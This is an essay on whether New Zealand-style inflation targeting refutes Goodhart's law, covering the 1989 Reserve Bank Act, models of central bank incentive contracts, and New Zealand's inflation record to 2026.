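# Inflation targeting as a counterexample to Goodhart's law

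## What inflation targeting is and how it became an argument against Goodhart's law

Inflation targeting is a form of monetary policy in which a central bank adjusts interest rates or the money supply to keep inflation near a published number or range. Either the government or the bank itself sets this target. New Zealand began the practice at the end of the 1980s, and most large economies have since adopted it.

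Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is best known in the form "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People apply it to exam results, hospital waiting times and the scores that engineers use to train AI systems. The law as worded allows no exceptions, so it is false if the inflation figure has remained a good measure since central banks began to aim at it.

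### Inflation and how a central bank affects it

Inflation is a rise in prices in general, rather than in the price of one thing. The usual measure is the consumer price index (CPI), the official index of what a typical household's purchases cost. Statisticians list goods and services, weight each by its share of household spending, and regularly collect the prices. If the whole list cost $1,000 a year ago and costs $1,020 now, annual inflation is 2%. The CPI tends to overstate the rise in the cost of living, partly because shoppers switch to cheaper goods when prices change and partly because goods improve.

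Most central banks influence shop prices indirectly by setting a short-term interest rate, the rate at which they lend to commercial banks overnight and pay on those banks' deposits. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (Silverstone, 2014) reprints a flow chart from early 1987 showing how economists at the Reserve Bank of New Zealand thought tighter policy lowered inflation. Short-term interest rates rise, so banks pay more for deposits and charge more for loans, and households and firms put off purchases they would have borrowed for. Demand for domestic goods falls, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. Higher rates also draw in money from abroad, which pushes up the currency and makes imports cheaper in local money. The chart has a separate branch for expectations, because firms and unions that expect low inflation settle for smaller rises in prices and wages.

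These effects take time. Silverstone and a colleague asked about 25 of the Bank's economists to estimate the delays. Their combined estimate was that a lasting change in short-term rates takes two and a half months to change what banks charge their customers. They put the delay at six months for consumption and six and a half for investment. A lasting change in the exchange rate was estimated to take eight months to alter demand for domestic goods. Prices move later still. By 1999 the Bank was looking six to eight quarters ahead when it set policy, according to its deputy governor, Sherwin (1999), in the speech *Mr Sherwin discusses the origins of New Zealand’s inflation targeting regime*. A bank that raises rates today is therefore acting on inflation 18 months to two years away, which it can only forecast. For this reason the Swedish economist Lars Svensson prefers the name "inflation forecast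 targeting". The delay also makes any single inflation figure poor evidence of whether the bank is doing its job.

### Instruments, targets, goals and proxies

The dispute over Goodhart's law involves three terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a head teacher tells a school caretaker to keep the classrooms warm. The caretaker directly controls only the boiler dial, which is the *instrument*. Turning the dial heats the water in the pipes, and the caretaker may decide to hold the water at 60 degrees, believing that this will warm the rooms. The water temperature is then an *intermediate target*, a quantity that someone steers because they believe it affects the final goal. The *final goal*, which people value for its own sake, is that pupils and teachers are comfortable.

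Comfort in the classrooms is hard to measure, so the head teacher checks a thermometer in the corridor, which in past winters has risen and fallen with it. The thermometer reading is a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the goal because the two have moved together. If the caretaker, afraid of losing the job, puts a lamp under the thermometer, that is *gaming*, which means improving the figure without doing anything for the goal.

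In monetary policy the instrument is usually the short-term interest rate, and the classic intermediate target is the money supply, the amount of money in circulation. Economists had observed that money and prices rose together, and central banks could influence money more directly than prices. *Inflation Targeting in New Zealand* (2018), by McDermott and Williams, two officials of New Zealand's central bank, reports that most members of the OECD, a group of richer economies, were announcing some target for money or credit by the early 1980s. Many of those targets, including Britain's, had disappointing results. Under inflation targeting, a central bank drops the intermediate target and targets inflation directly. Economists and critics of targets disagree about whether inflation is then the final goal or only an indicator of some wider idea of a healthy economy.

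### How New Zealand came to its target

New Zealand had one of the worst inflation records in the rich world. McDermott and Williams report that consumer prices rose by around 10 to 15% a year from the early 1970s, well above the rate in the country's main trading partners. Governments occasionally tightened policy but reversed course when output and jobs suffered. The best-known case comes from Don Brash, governor of the Reserve Bank from 1988 to 2002. In *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation* (2008), he writes that throughout 1981 the Bank confidentially warned Robert Muldoon, who was both prime minister and finance minister, that inflationary pressure was building. Muldoon faced an election late that year. He did not tighten policy, won narrowly, and froze wages and prices in 1982.

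A Labour government took office in July 1984 with Roger Douglas as finance minister. It floated the currency, lifted the controls and told the Bank to bring inflation down, leaving the day-to-day decisions to the Bank. Inflation rose at first, as prices jumped when the freeze ended and a new 10% tax on goods and services helped push the CPI rate to 18.9% in the year to June 1987. Douglas also wanted to "Muldoon-proof" the Bank, a phrase recorded in *Legislating for independence* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. In 1986 he asked officials how to stop a future government from using the Bank as Muldoon had.

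Their answer followed from a wider reform of the public service, which gave managers freedom to manage and in return held them accountable for measurable outputs. A central bank's output was hard to define. Officials considered the monetary base, roughly the cash and bank reserves that a central bank issues. Sherwin records that the idea failed because nobody could find a stable relationship between the monetary base and price stability, the outcome ministers wanted. The officials therefore decided to hold the Bank responsible for pursuing price stability itself. They had rejected the proxy before anyone used it as a target. The Bank's own economists were divided. When Silverstone and a colleague asked them in March 1987 whether the Bank should have an explicit path for inflation, even one for internal use only, seven said yes and five said no.

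Douglas announced a target in a television interview before this deliberation was finished. Inflation had fallen to about 8% by early 1988, and he feared that the public would expect the government to settle for something between 5 and 7%. To change those expectations, he said on 1 April that policy would aim at "around 0, or 0 to 1%" within a couple of years. He had consulted neither officials nor, apparently, cabinet colleagues, and the Reserve Bank was as surprised as everyone else. McDermott and Williams describe the original target as primarily a "communications device".

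In the following weeks officials turned the remark into a range of 0 to 2%. According to Brash, the Bank assumed that the CPI overstated inflation by about one percentage point, so it treated a measured rate of 1% as stable prices and allowed a margin of one point either side because monetary policy is imprecise. A later history, Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025), says the Bank simply added a point for measurement bias to the top of Douglas's range. It also quotes Michael Reddell, then head of the Bank's monetary policy unit, who said that the figure was settled "more by osmosis than by ministerial sign-off". Neither account describes anyone calculating which rate of inflation would be best for the economy. Brash had expected to reach the range by March 1993, but the finance minister of the day asked about the end of 1992 instead because he liked the sound of "0 to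 2 by '92".

Parliament passed the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act in December 1989, and it came into force in February 1990. The previous law had listed production, trade and full employment among the Bank's objectives alongside stable prices. Section 8 of the new Act gave monetary policy one objective, "achieving and maintaining stability in the general level of prices". Section 9 required the finance minister to agree policy targets with each incoming governor. The governor alone then decided how to meet the targets, but had to publish regular explanations and could lose the job for "inadequate performance". A government could override the agreement, but only in public. No member voted against the bill, although Sherwin notes that 10 of the 23 submissions to the parliamentary committee raised concerns about the single objective.

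On 2 March 1990, the minister and the governor signed the first Policy Targets Agreement, the kind of public contract that set the inflation target until 2019. Its text, published in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), called for annual inflation of 0 to 2% by the year ending December 1992. The agreement described the CPI as "not entirely suitable" because New Zealand's version counted both the purchase price of houses and the cost of mortgages, which few other countries' indices did. It adopted the CPI "for practical purposes" but required the Bank to publish a second index without that flaw, calculated in a way that reputable outsiders could check. The governor could reopen the target if the two indices diverged by half a point or more in 1992 or 1993. He could also reopen it after a change in sales tax, a large swing in export or import prices, or a natural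 disaster, but not because of wage rises.

Later agreements widened the range to 0–3% in 1996, moved it to 1–3% in 2002, and added a focus on the 2% midpoint in 2012.

Other countries followed within a few years. Sherwin lists Canada in February 1991, the United Kingdom in October 1992, Sweden in January 1993, Finland in February 1993, Australia in the same year and Spain in November 1994. Italy, Greece and Portugal had published inflation targets at times in the early 1980s, and Sweden had tried something similar in the 1930s, but none had built a full system around them. The early adopters did not all target the same index. Britain's excluded mortgage interest, and Australia used a measure of "underlying" inflation until 1998.

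When Canada's governor met foreign central bankers in March 1991, the prevailing view was that inflation targets were extremely unlikely to be met and that missing them would damage the bank's credibility, according to a former Canadian deputy governor quoted in Works in Progress. The doubts had some basis, since simulations put a good part of the likely outcomes well outside Canada's target range. By 2014, however, more than 25 countries had some form of inflation targeting agreement, according to Silverstone.

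### The two wordings of the law, and Goodhart's part in the reform

Goodhart stated the law in a 1975 article on British monetary policy, more than a decade before New Zealand's reform. He wrote that a statistical regularity, meaning a pattern that people have noticed in past data, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Two decades later, the anthropologist Strathern (1997) wrote the version about a measure becoming a target in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the spread of audit in British universities.

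Goodhart originally wrote about relationships between two things, such as the corridor thermometer and the comfort of the classrooms, and claimed only that such relationships *tend* to collapse when somebody relies on them to control one of the two. The popular wording drops both the relationship and the hedge, and makes a claim about every measure that anyone adopts as a target. Current usage is wider still. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, note that people apply the name to several distinct failures, all of which occur when someone pushes a metric so hard that further improvement in it is useless or harmful. Goodhart kept to the original wording. Goodhart (2006), in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, repeated it word for word three decades after the original article and asked whether it could help to explain the euro area's experience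 with inflation.

Goodhart also advised on New Zealand's reform. In late 1986 a Treasury adviser proposed turning the Reserve Bank into a state-owned enterprise, a government company run on commercial lines. The Bank's board wanted independent advice, and for its March 1987 meeting it received a six-page commentary from Goodhart, a professor at the London School of Economics who had been an adviser at the Bank of England. Reddell, who took charge of the Bank's monetary policy section later that year, describes the paper in a blog post, *An expert weighed in on Reserve Bank reform*. Goodhart wanted the finance minister to be less involved in conducting policy and thought the Bank should decide for itself what rate of inflation to aim at. He also proposed paying senior officials partly in options that would gain value if the Bank hit its target, but he had doubts about separating monetary policy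 too far from decisions on tax and spending.

The final law differed from this advice by having the minister and the governor agree the target together. Goodhart still supported it, and testified in favour of the bill to Parliament's Finance and Expenditure Committee in 1989. According to Reddell, this gave the government academic support to set against the views of New Zealand's university macroeconomists, most of whom were at least sceptical.

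In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, the writer Dan Davies calls Goodhart one of the international advisers on the drafting of the Act. He concludes that nobody can cite Goodhart as an opponent of targets in general, or even of targets based on a measure as contested as the CPI. Davies may slightly overstate Goodhart's role, since Reddell describes him as giving an opinion on an earlier proposal and then publicly supporting the finished bill, but the conclusion holds on that description too. Goodhart's conduct can't settle whether his law is true, but it is a fair guide to how he understood it. If he had thought that every measure fails once it becomes a target, he would hardly have gone before a parliamentary committee to support this one.

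### The counterexample, premise by premise

Davies writes that the popular wording, "while catchy, can't be right", and cites New Zealand's Act as the first piece of evidence. The full argument from inflation targeting has four premises.

1. Inflation was a published target, with consequences attached for the people responsible for it.
2. Inflation stayed near the target for decades, in part because of the target.
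3. Nobody gamed the inflation figure, and it still measures what it measured before.
4. The inflation figure is a measure in the sense that Goodhart's law requires.

*Conclusion:* it is false that every measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

One genuine exception is enough to refute a claim about all cases. The argument that inflation targeting is such an exception has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false. If central bank governors had nothing to lose by missing the target, there was no pressure on the measure and so no test of the law. If inflation stayed low for other reasons, such as cheap imports or an absence of oil shocks, central banks may never have controlled it through the target. If officials improved the figure by changing the index or holding down the few prices that count most in it, the law held. And if inflation is not the kind of measure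 the law is about, its success as a target has no bearing on the law.

The conclusion is also narrower than it may look. It would rule out only using the law as a proof, by arguing that a measure must fail merely because somebody has made it a target. Targets could still *usually* spoil measures, which is probably all that many people mean when they quote the popular wording. The conclusion conflicts even less with Goodhart's original wording, where "tend" already allows for exceptions.

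The main reply, also from Davies, is to premise 4. It holds that CPI inflation is an output, meaning that it is what policymakers care about, or very close to it, rather than a proxy for something else. Goodhart's law in its original wording is about proxies, so it never applied to an inflation target. If the reply is right, New Zealand's experience refutes Strathern's wording but not Goodhart's.

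## What central bankers stood to gain or lose by the target

Premise 1 of the counterexample holds only if central bankers had a real reason to hit the target. Economists studied central bankers' incentives both before and after New Zealand's reform. They suspected that a central bank left to its own judgement would let inflation run too high, and tried to work out what a government should ask of the bank, or threaten it with, to prevent this.

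### Why a well-meaning central bank might inflate

Muldoon's refusal to tighten policy before the 1981 election has an obvious explanation, which is that he wanted to win. The theory of *inflation bias* arrives at the same result without any bad motive. It goes back to papers by Kydland and Prescott in 1977 and by Barro and Gordon in 1983, and Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, build on much the following version. Society's loss in a given year, meaning how far the economy falls short of what people want, is

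L = ½(π − π*)² + ½λ(y − k)²

and output depends on inflation through

y = π − πᵉ + ε

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is actual inflation, and π* is the rate that would be best for society, both in per cent a year.
- πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed wages.
- y is output, as a percentage above or below the level the economy can sustain.
- k is the output that society would like, on the same scale.
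- λ (lambda) is the weight society gives to output relative to inflation.
- ε (epsilon) is a shock to supply, such as a drought or a good harvest, which averages out at zero.

Squaring the misses makes a large one count for much more than a small one, and makes falling short count as well as overshooting. The factors of one half only simplify the algebra. The second equation holds because workers and firms set wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour is cheap relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire and produce more. Expected inflation has no such effect. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (2001) explain in *Fiscal Policy and Inflation Targets* that taxes and imperfect labour markets hold output down, so society would like more output than the economy sustains, which makes k greater than zero.

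Let π* be 2, λ be 0.5 and k be 3, and suppose there is no shock. If everybody expects 2% inflation and the bank delivers it, output is at its sustainable level and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 3², or 2.25. But once wages are fixed, inflation of 3% would raise output by 1% and reduce the loss to 1.5. A bank that sincerely wants to minimise society's loss will therefore choose 3%.

Wage-setters can work this out too. If they expect 3%, the bank's best choice becomes 3.33%, and so on upwards. In general the bank takes expectations as given and raises inflation until the cost of a little more equals the value of the extra output:

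(π − π*) + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0

The process stops when the public expects what the bank will in fact do. Setting π equal to πᵉ and the shock to zero gives

πᵉ = π* + λk = 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5%

At 3.5% inflation, the bank no longer wants to surprise anyone. Output is back at its sustainable level, so society has gained nothing from the extra 1.5 points of inflation, called the inflation bias, and the loss is 3.375 when it could have been 2.25.

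The trouble comes from *discretion*, the bank's freedom to decide anew each year. If it could bind itself to a rule, it would hold inflation at 2% on average and still let inflation rise or fall to offset part of each shock. Under the best rule, a drought that would otherwise cut output by 3% (ε = −3) raises inflation to 3% for a year and cuts output by only 2%.

### Three ways to remove the bias

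Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a "conservative" central banker, one who cares more about inflation than society does. In the model this means a smaller λ. With a λ of 0.1, the bias shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, and inflation averages 2.3%. But a banker who cares less about output also does less to protect it from shocks, so output in the drought falls by 2.7% instead of 2%.

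Carl Walsh proposed changing the central banker's rewards while leaving the banker's preferences alone. *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability* (Walsh 1995) describes the idea as an incentive contract that depends only on the inflation rate the bank achieves. The bank incurs a penalty proportional to inflation. Setting the penalty at λk per point, or 1.5 in the example, adds 1.5 to the left-hand side of the bank's condition above and cancels the bias exactly. Because each additional point adds the same penalty at any level of inflation, the bank still has the right incentive to let inflation rise in a drought and fall after a good harvest.

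Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, Conservative Central Banks and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a government can get the same result by setting a lower inflation target. It proposes a target equal to the best inflation rate less the bias, which here is 2 − 1.5, or 0.5%. The bank aims at 0.5%, gives in to the usual temptation to inflate, and ends up at 2%. Lowering the target by 1.5 points is equivalent to imposing Walsh's penalty, because ½(π − 0.5)² equals ½(π − 2)² plus 1.5π, apart from a constant.

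| Arrangement | Average inflation | Inflation in the drought | Output in the drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | 2% | 3% | −2% |
| Discretion, society's own objective | 3.5% | 4.5% | −2% |
| Rogoff's banker (λ = 0.1) | 2.3% | 2.6% | −2.7% |
| Walsh's penalty (1.5 per point) | 2% | 3% | −2% |
| Svensson's target (0.5%) | 2% | 3% | −2% |

The row for discretion is surprising because the government gives the bank exactly its own objective and the bank pursues it faithfully, yet the result is worse by that objective than under either Walsh's contract or Svensson's target. The best objective to give an agent can therefore differ from the principal's own, even when both concern the same variable and the two parties agree about everything. A government that wants 2% inflation may do best to ask for 0.5%, and engineers choosing a reward for an AI system may likewise do best with one that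 differs from their own objective.

However, the correction has to be the right size. If the government assigns a 0.5% target to a banker who has no wish to push output above its sustainable level (so k is zero for that banker), inflation will average 0.5%. Some economists doubt that real central bankers feel the temptation at all. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that a central bank with discretion need not produce an inflation bias, because it can respond to booms and slumps while keeping average inflation wherever it likes. Persson and Tabellini accept that central banks may have learned that chasing high output backfires, but they also cite recent work suggesting that political pressure could bring the problem back.

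Svensson's remedy also runs into trouble when the bias is large. If k were 5, the bias would be 2.5 points and the assigned target −0.5%, so the government would be telling the bank to aim for falling prices. Lossani and colleagues find the same problem in a model where society tolerates some inflation only because it brings the government revenue. A target alone would then have to be negative to remove the bias, and the government would need Walsh's penalty as well.

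New Zealand's officials did not calculate their range in this way, and most of the theory of central bank contracts appeared after the first agreement. The theory serves here as a benchmark for the incentives the reform created.

### When interest rates cannot fall any further

All three remedies push inflation down, but after the financial crisis of 2008 many central banks had the opposite problem. They had cut interest rates to around zero and could not cut them much further. A bank in that position would like the public to expect *more* inflation, because someone who borrows at zero and expects prices to rise by 3% is in effect paying a rate of −3%, and so has good reason to borrow and spend. But a bank that sets its policy anew each year ignores this benefit of higher expectations, just as it ignores the harm they do in normal times.

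Persson and Tabellini put both problems into one model. With some probability, demand is so weak that the interest rate hits its floor and the central bank cannot control inflation. Otherwise, the bank controls inflation as before. The best policy is to aim somewhat above society's ideal inflation rate in normal times, so that expectations are already higher when a slump comes. In their example, if the ideal rate is 2% and interest rates are at the floor a quarter of the time, the target should be about 2.5%. They estimate that a 3% target would be justified only if interest rates were at the floor more than 40% of the time. The model is deliberately simple and they treat these figures as rough, but they see little support in them for the 4% target that some economists proposed after the crisis.

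The penalty also changes, because the ordinary bias calls for penalizing inflation while the risk of hitting the floor calls for rewarding it. In the same example, the two cancel when the ordinary bias is about 0.6 points, and if the bias is any smaller, the bank should be rewarded for higher inflation. Persson and Tabellini would also hold the bank liable for inflation only while interest rates are above the floor, since it makes no sense to punish people for what they can't control. They know of no central bank that works this way. The British government, for instance, kept the Bank of England's target at 2% through long periods when rates could go no lower.

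A government that wants 2% inflation might therefore ask for less or more than that, depending on which problem is worse. Persson and Tabellini build on Svensson's point by adding that the gap between the goal and the best target can change direction when circumstances change.

### Who enforces the contract

McCallum's second objection is that a contract between a government and its central bank "merely relocate[s]" the motive for surprise inflation. In the example, once workers have agreed to wages based on 2% inflation, inflation of 3% cuts society's loss from 2.25 to 1.5. The government has the same loss function as the bank, so it prefers this result and does not want to collect the penalty. Wage-setters can foresee this. If they expect the government to waive the penalty, they expect 3.5% inflation from the start, and the contract achieves nothing.

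Walsh replies that governments find it harder to change institutions than policies. A minister who writes the objective into law must go back to Parliament, or at least make a public announcement, to escape it. Walsh also argues that a threat of dismissal is easier to believe than a threat of a fine. The government may welcome the surprise inflation, but it still wants low inflation in future and can quickly appoint someone else, so it loses little by firing the governor.

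Others have developed the first half of this reply. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, show how political institutions can slow the rewriting of a contract, make it less rewarding or block it. Al-Nowaihi and Levine, in *Independent but Accountable*, concede that a contract cannot by itself bind two sides who would both like to rewrite it. But they say everybody can see the rewriting, so a government that does it damages its reputation. Lossani and colleagues add that the government stands to gain more by abandoning a lower target, so if breaking the agreement would do the government little harm, the public will believe only fairly high targets.

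New Zealand's law relied on this kind of publicity. A public override of the agreement lapsed after twelve months unless the government renewed it. In a 1996 speech, *Reducing Inflation in New Zealand*, Brash asked his audience to imagine a finance minister who wants easier money before an election. The minister's only lawful route is to announce that stable prices are no longer the objective. Brash thought the announcement would raise interest rates and weaken the currency, and the minister would lose votes.

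In mid-1990, a few months before an election, the finance minister presented an expansionary budget. As Brash recalled in 2008, long-term interest rates rose, the currency fell, and the Bank responded by tightening policy. The situation was much like 1981 but had the opposite outcome, and the government did not override the agreement. After the election, however, the new government and Brash postponed the deadline for reaching 0 to 2% inflation by a year, to the end of 1993. McCallum's worry was fair, since the parties rewrote the contract within its first year. They did so openly and changed only the deadline, though they later changed the range as well.

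### The dismissal clause and the story about the governor's pay

*Time to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (Reddell, 2015) explains that the designers of the 1989 Act put the governor in sole charge of monetary policy so that there could be no doubt whom to dismiss if things went wrong. Brash remembers asking the minister in early 1989 why the agreement would be with the governor and not with the Bank. The minister answered that nobody could fire the whole Bank, or realistically even the whole board, but "we sure as hell can fire the Governor!"

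A committee of the Bank's non-executive directors, who took no part in policy decisions, monitored whether the governor kept to the agreement. According to *Strategic Choices in Inflation Targeting* (2000), the committee reported to the minister from time to time and could recommend the governor's dismissal.

*Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?* (Walsh, 1995) argues that the Act comes close to the best contract because it amounts to a rule that the governor is dismissed if inflation passes a critical level. Such a rule can have the same effect as a proportional penalty, since no bank controls inflation precisely and aiming for higher inflation raises the chance of exceeding that level. The critical level should move with supply shocks and with errors in the price index, and Walsh found that the Act and the agreement's list of exceptions roughly allowed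 for this. But because the government could renegotiate the target, it had an incentive to set the critical level too high, so some inflation bias would remain.

The arrangement also differed from Walsh's model, in which the penalty is a small correction to the aims of a bank that already cares about output as much as society does. A bank that took the Act's single objective literally would behave like an extreme version of Rogoff's banker and let output absorb the full effect of every shock. The exceptions in the agreement partly remedied this.

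Many people came to believe that the contract also tied the governor's salary to hitting the inflation target. Reddell writes in *An expert weighed in on Reserve Bank reform* that it never did, and that he and his colleagues spent a lot of time rebutting the story. He had not known where the idea came from until he read Goodhart's 1987 proposal to pay senior staff partly in options.

Reddell is scathing about the proposal. He points out that a private firm operates in a market it cannot control, whereas a central bank can do whatever it takes to reach a target, regardless of the short-run harm. He also thinks it is politically impossible to pay officials a bonus for decisions that put people out of work, at least for a time. Goodhart's paper did not mention the lost output.

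The model supports the first of these complaints. A bonus for being close to the target adds weight to inflation misses but not to output. If the bonus made inflation misses count five times as much to the bank, the effect would be the same as cutting λ from 0.5 to 0.1. The government would have turned an ordinary banker into Rogoff's conservative one, with the same weak response to a drought. Goodhart also wanted the Bank to choose its own target, but Walsh argues against letting an agent pick the measure that others will judge it by. Society gains by appointing a banker more conservative than itself, but by the same reasoning that banker would gain by handing policy to someone even more conservative, and so on until the bank gives unemployment no weight, however much the public cares about it.

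### What happened when inflation passed 2%

In early 1995 Walsh wrote that the system "has not really been tested" and that rising inflation that year would show how much power the dismissal clause had. On the measure the Bank used to judge itself, inflation had stayed within the range since 1991, though always in the top half. From June 1995 it was at 2% or slightly above. By the time Brash gave his 1996 speech, the Bank expected inflation to peak at 2.6% in the year to September and fall back below 2% in the first half of 1997.

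"So how come I still have my job?" he asked his audience. The non-executive directors had formally reviewed his performance twice in the past year, both times because the Bank's own projections showed inflation leaving the range. They asked why inflation was going to leave the range, what policy had been a year or so earlier, when a tighter stance might have prevented it, and what the reasoning was at the time. They also examined the quality of the Bank's forecasting methods and whether inflation would return to the range promptly. Both times they found in his favour.

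Brash had no doubt that the directors took into account that policy had been plainly tight since 1994 and that the Bank had consistently been gloomier about inflation than most other forecasters. The wording of the agreement also helped, because it required him to run policy "with the intention" of keeping inflation in the range, so a figure outside it was not in itself grounds for dismissal. The finance minister accepted the directors' judgement, but both the minister and the directors put on record that their verdict depended on inflation returning to the range reasonably soon. Their exchange of reports and replies was public.

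Te Ara's explanation is simpler: New Zealand had lived with much higher inflation in the two decades before the reform, so a small breach did not cost Brash his job. The agreement did not set so loose a standard. If this comparison was what counted, the governor was in much less danger than the contract implied, and would have been safe with inflation at 3% or perhaps 4%.

### How strong the pressure was

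The Act failed its first test as a dismissal rule of the kind Walsh described, because inflation breached the target and the governor stayed. Yet Brash seems to have taken the target seriously before the breach. The interest rate on 90-day bank bills rose from around 4.5% in January 1994 to over 9% that December, and from then until he spoke it remained between 8.2 and 10.3%. He was still holding policy tight a little over a month before the October 1996 election, when the party in government was the one he had stood for as a parliamentary candidate in 1981. He says that he was never tempted to ease, and that he could not have got away with it because he would have had to justify the change in a published statement and convince the Bank's own economists and scores of financial market analysts.

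Brash had a personal interest in calling the reviews rigorous, since he was a governor who had just survived two of them. He told his 1996 audience that nobody should regard them as "hollow" and that he spoke from "uncomfortable recent experience". The details partly support him. The directors looked for bad forecasting and bad reasoning, and could have found either. They also published a conditional verdict that would have been awkward to repeat if inflation had kept rising.

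Public opinion added to the pressure, with 73% of New Zealanders in a survey for the Bank favouring low inflation as its main objective. Of the seven parties with some prospect of seats in 1996, none that named an inflation target wanted to go above 3.5%, so a governor who let inflation drift could not count on politicians to defend him.

Pressure could also reach the governor in private, where the Act's publicity rules did not help. In The Spinoff's *How Ruth Richardson tested Reserve Bank independence* (2025), the former finance minister Ruth Richardson disclosed that she had sent an "emissary" to Brash in 1991, and admitted this went "close to the line". Brash has said he cannot recall any minister or governing-party MP criticising the Bank's policy as too tight during his 14 years as governor. Both statements can be true if the criticism was private, or if the message was about something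 else.

Elsewhere the formal penalties were milder. The governor of the Bank of England must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. Sweden's parliament has commissioned outside experts to evaluate its central bank, the Riksbank, roughly every five years, and Goodhart was one of the two who covered 2005 to 2010. The Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Riksbank all chose their own inflation targets, which Persson and Tabellini say makes them less accountable than if somebody else had set the target. They suspect that central bankers care much less about material rewards than about their reputation among people whose opinion they value, and give the example of a Riksbank official whom a well-known economist criticises at a widely reported hearing.

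Premise 1 therefore holds, but the pressure was moderate and came mainly through reputation. New Zealand's governor also faced a small but real chance of losing his job. Walsh regards fairly weak incentives as the right choice when a bank has to weigh inflation against output in the short run. They also make inflation targeting a gentler test of Goodhart's law than the popular picture of a governor paid by results suggests. When inflation missed the target, the people who judged Brash asked why and whether his decisions had been sensible, and an official who expects those questions has less to gain from manipulating the figure. Inflation targeting can show that a measure stays reliable under this sort of pressure, but it is not evidence that the CPI would have stayed reliable if the governor's income had depended on the figure and nobody had asked how he had reached it.

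## What inflation did after 1990, and how much the target explains

Premise 2 of the counterexample is that inflation stayed near its target for decades, in part because of the target. "Stayed near" could mean that a country sticks with inflation targeting after every miss, that inflation averages close to the target over many years, or that long-run expectations stay *anchored*, remaining near the target even when current inflation is far from it. New Zealand has stuck with inflation targeting, and its record is good on expectations and fair on the average. But inflation there has also spent long stretches outside the target range, and it is outside now.

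The claim that targets lowered inflation is harder to establish, because inflation fell across the rich world in the 1990s, in countries with and without targets.

### New Zealand's record

On the Bank's own "underlying" measure, inflation was within the original range from 1991, two years ahead of the revised deadline, until June 1995, when it reached 2.2%. McDermott and Williams attribute that first breach to bad weather, which raised fruit and vegetable prices. The full CPI rose by 4.6% over the same year. It still included mortgage interest, which the Bank had driven up by tightening policy.

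For the next few years inflation stayed at or just above the top of the range. *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan 2004) puts average CPI inflation from 1993 to 2001 at 2.0% a year. The midpoint of the range was 1% until late 1996 and 1.5% after that, so on this measure the Bank overshot the midpoint by between half a percentage point and one point. In 2002 a new agreement raised the midpoint to 2%, roughly what inflation had already averaged.

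Higher oil prices drove inflation well above the new 1–3% band in 2008. The Bank did not try to force inflation back into the band at once. With the world economy in crisis, it cut its policy rate by 5.75 percentage points between June 2008 and June 2009, and longer-term expectations remained inside the band. In the 2010s the problem was persistently low inflation, as in many other countries.

The largest miss followed the pandemic. Inflation peaked at 7.3% in 2022, according to investingLive's *RBNZ review says rate hikes curbed inflation* (2025), and the Bank raised its policy rate from 0.25% in October 2021 to 5.5% by May 2023. Monetary Frameworks' *New Zealand*, an entry in a catalogue of monetary regimes, reports that one-year inflation expectations rose above 3%, two-year expectations did so only briefly in 2022, and five-year expectations never did. Inflation had returned to the target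 band by September 2024.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Strong progress made on post-COVID-19 recommendations for monetary policy* (2025) uses simulations on the Bank's own forecasting model to examine whether it could have avoided missing its target. In the simulations, raising interest rates earlier or faster would have made inflation only slightly lower in 2022. To keep inflation inside the band throughout, the Bank would have had to accept a downturn probably worse than the one in 2008. The Bank was assessing its own decisions, but the result is believable because monetary policy takes time to affect inflation. Preventing the 2022 peak would have meant tightening policy sharply in 2020, during the first months of the pandemic.

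Returning inflation to target gradually, while giving some weight to output and jobs, is called *flexible inflation targeting*. Central banks that do this sometimes choose to miss the target, so the number of quarters inflation spends outside the band is a poor measure of their success.

New Zealand's inflation is above the target band again. Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank holds cash rate at 2.75 pct* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for the year to June 2026 and 3.7% for the year to September. The September figure was lower than forecasters expected, as AAP's *Inflation below forecast but still hot in New Zealand* (2026) also reported, but the Bank expects 4.4% for the December quarter. It attributes most of that rise to fuel prices and disrupted energy markets. Fuel does not explain all of the inflation, since core measures, which limit the effect of the most volatile prices, have climbed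 to around 3%. In late October the Bank's policy committee voted four to three to leave its interest rate at 2.75%, but said it would probably have to tighten later. The governor, Anna Breman, repeated on 19 November that the aim was to return inflation to 2% over the medium term, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery* (2026).

The Bank's latest survey of expectations closed on 30 October. EconoTimes' *RBNZ Survey* (2026) gives the average answers:

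| Inflation expected | Previous survey | November 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 2.60% | 2.92% |
| Two years ahead | 2.34% | 2.36% |
| Five years ahead | 2.31% | 2.17% |
| Ten years ahead | 2.20% | 2.13% |

Respondents raised their inflation forecasts for the coming year by a third of a percentage point but lowered those for five and ten years ahead, as they would if their expectations were anchored. Westpac's *First Impression* (2026) concludes that expensive oil does not appear to have raised medium-term expectations. However, the survey covers only 44 business leaders and professional forecasters, and the Reserve Bank does not claim that they represent the public. People who read the Bank's statements for work may also be repeating the official target when asked about inflation in 2036.

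Razzak (2026), in *What The RBNZ Monetary Policy Statements Tell Us About Inflation Targeting*, reviews the Bank's statements from March 1990 to June 2025 and concludes that inflation averaged between 1 and 3% over that period. But the Bank systematically predicted too little inflation and did not foresee breaches of the upper limit.

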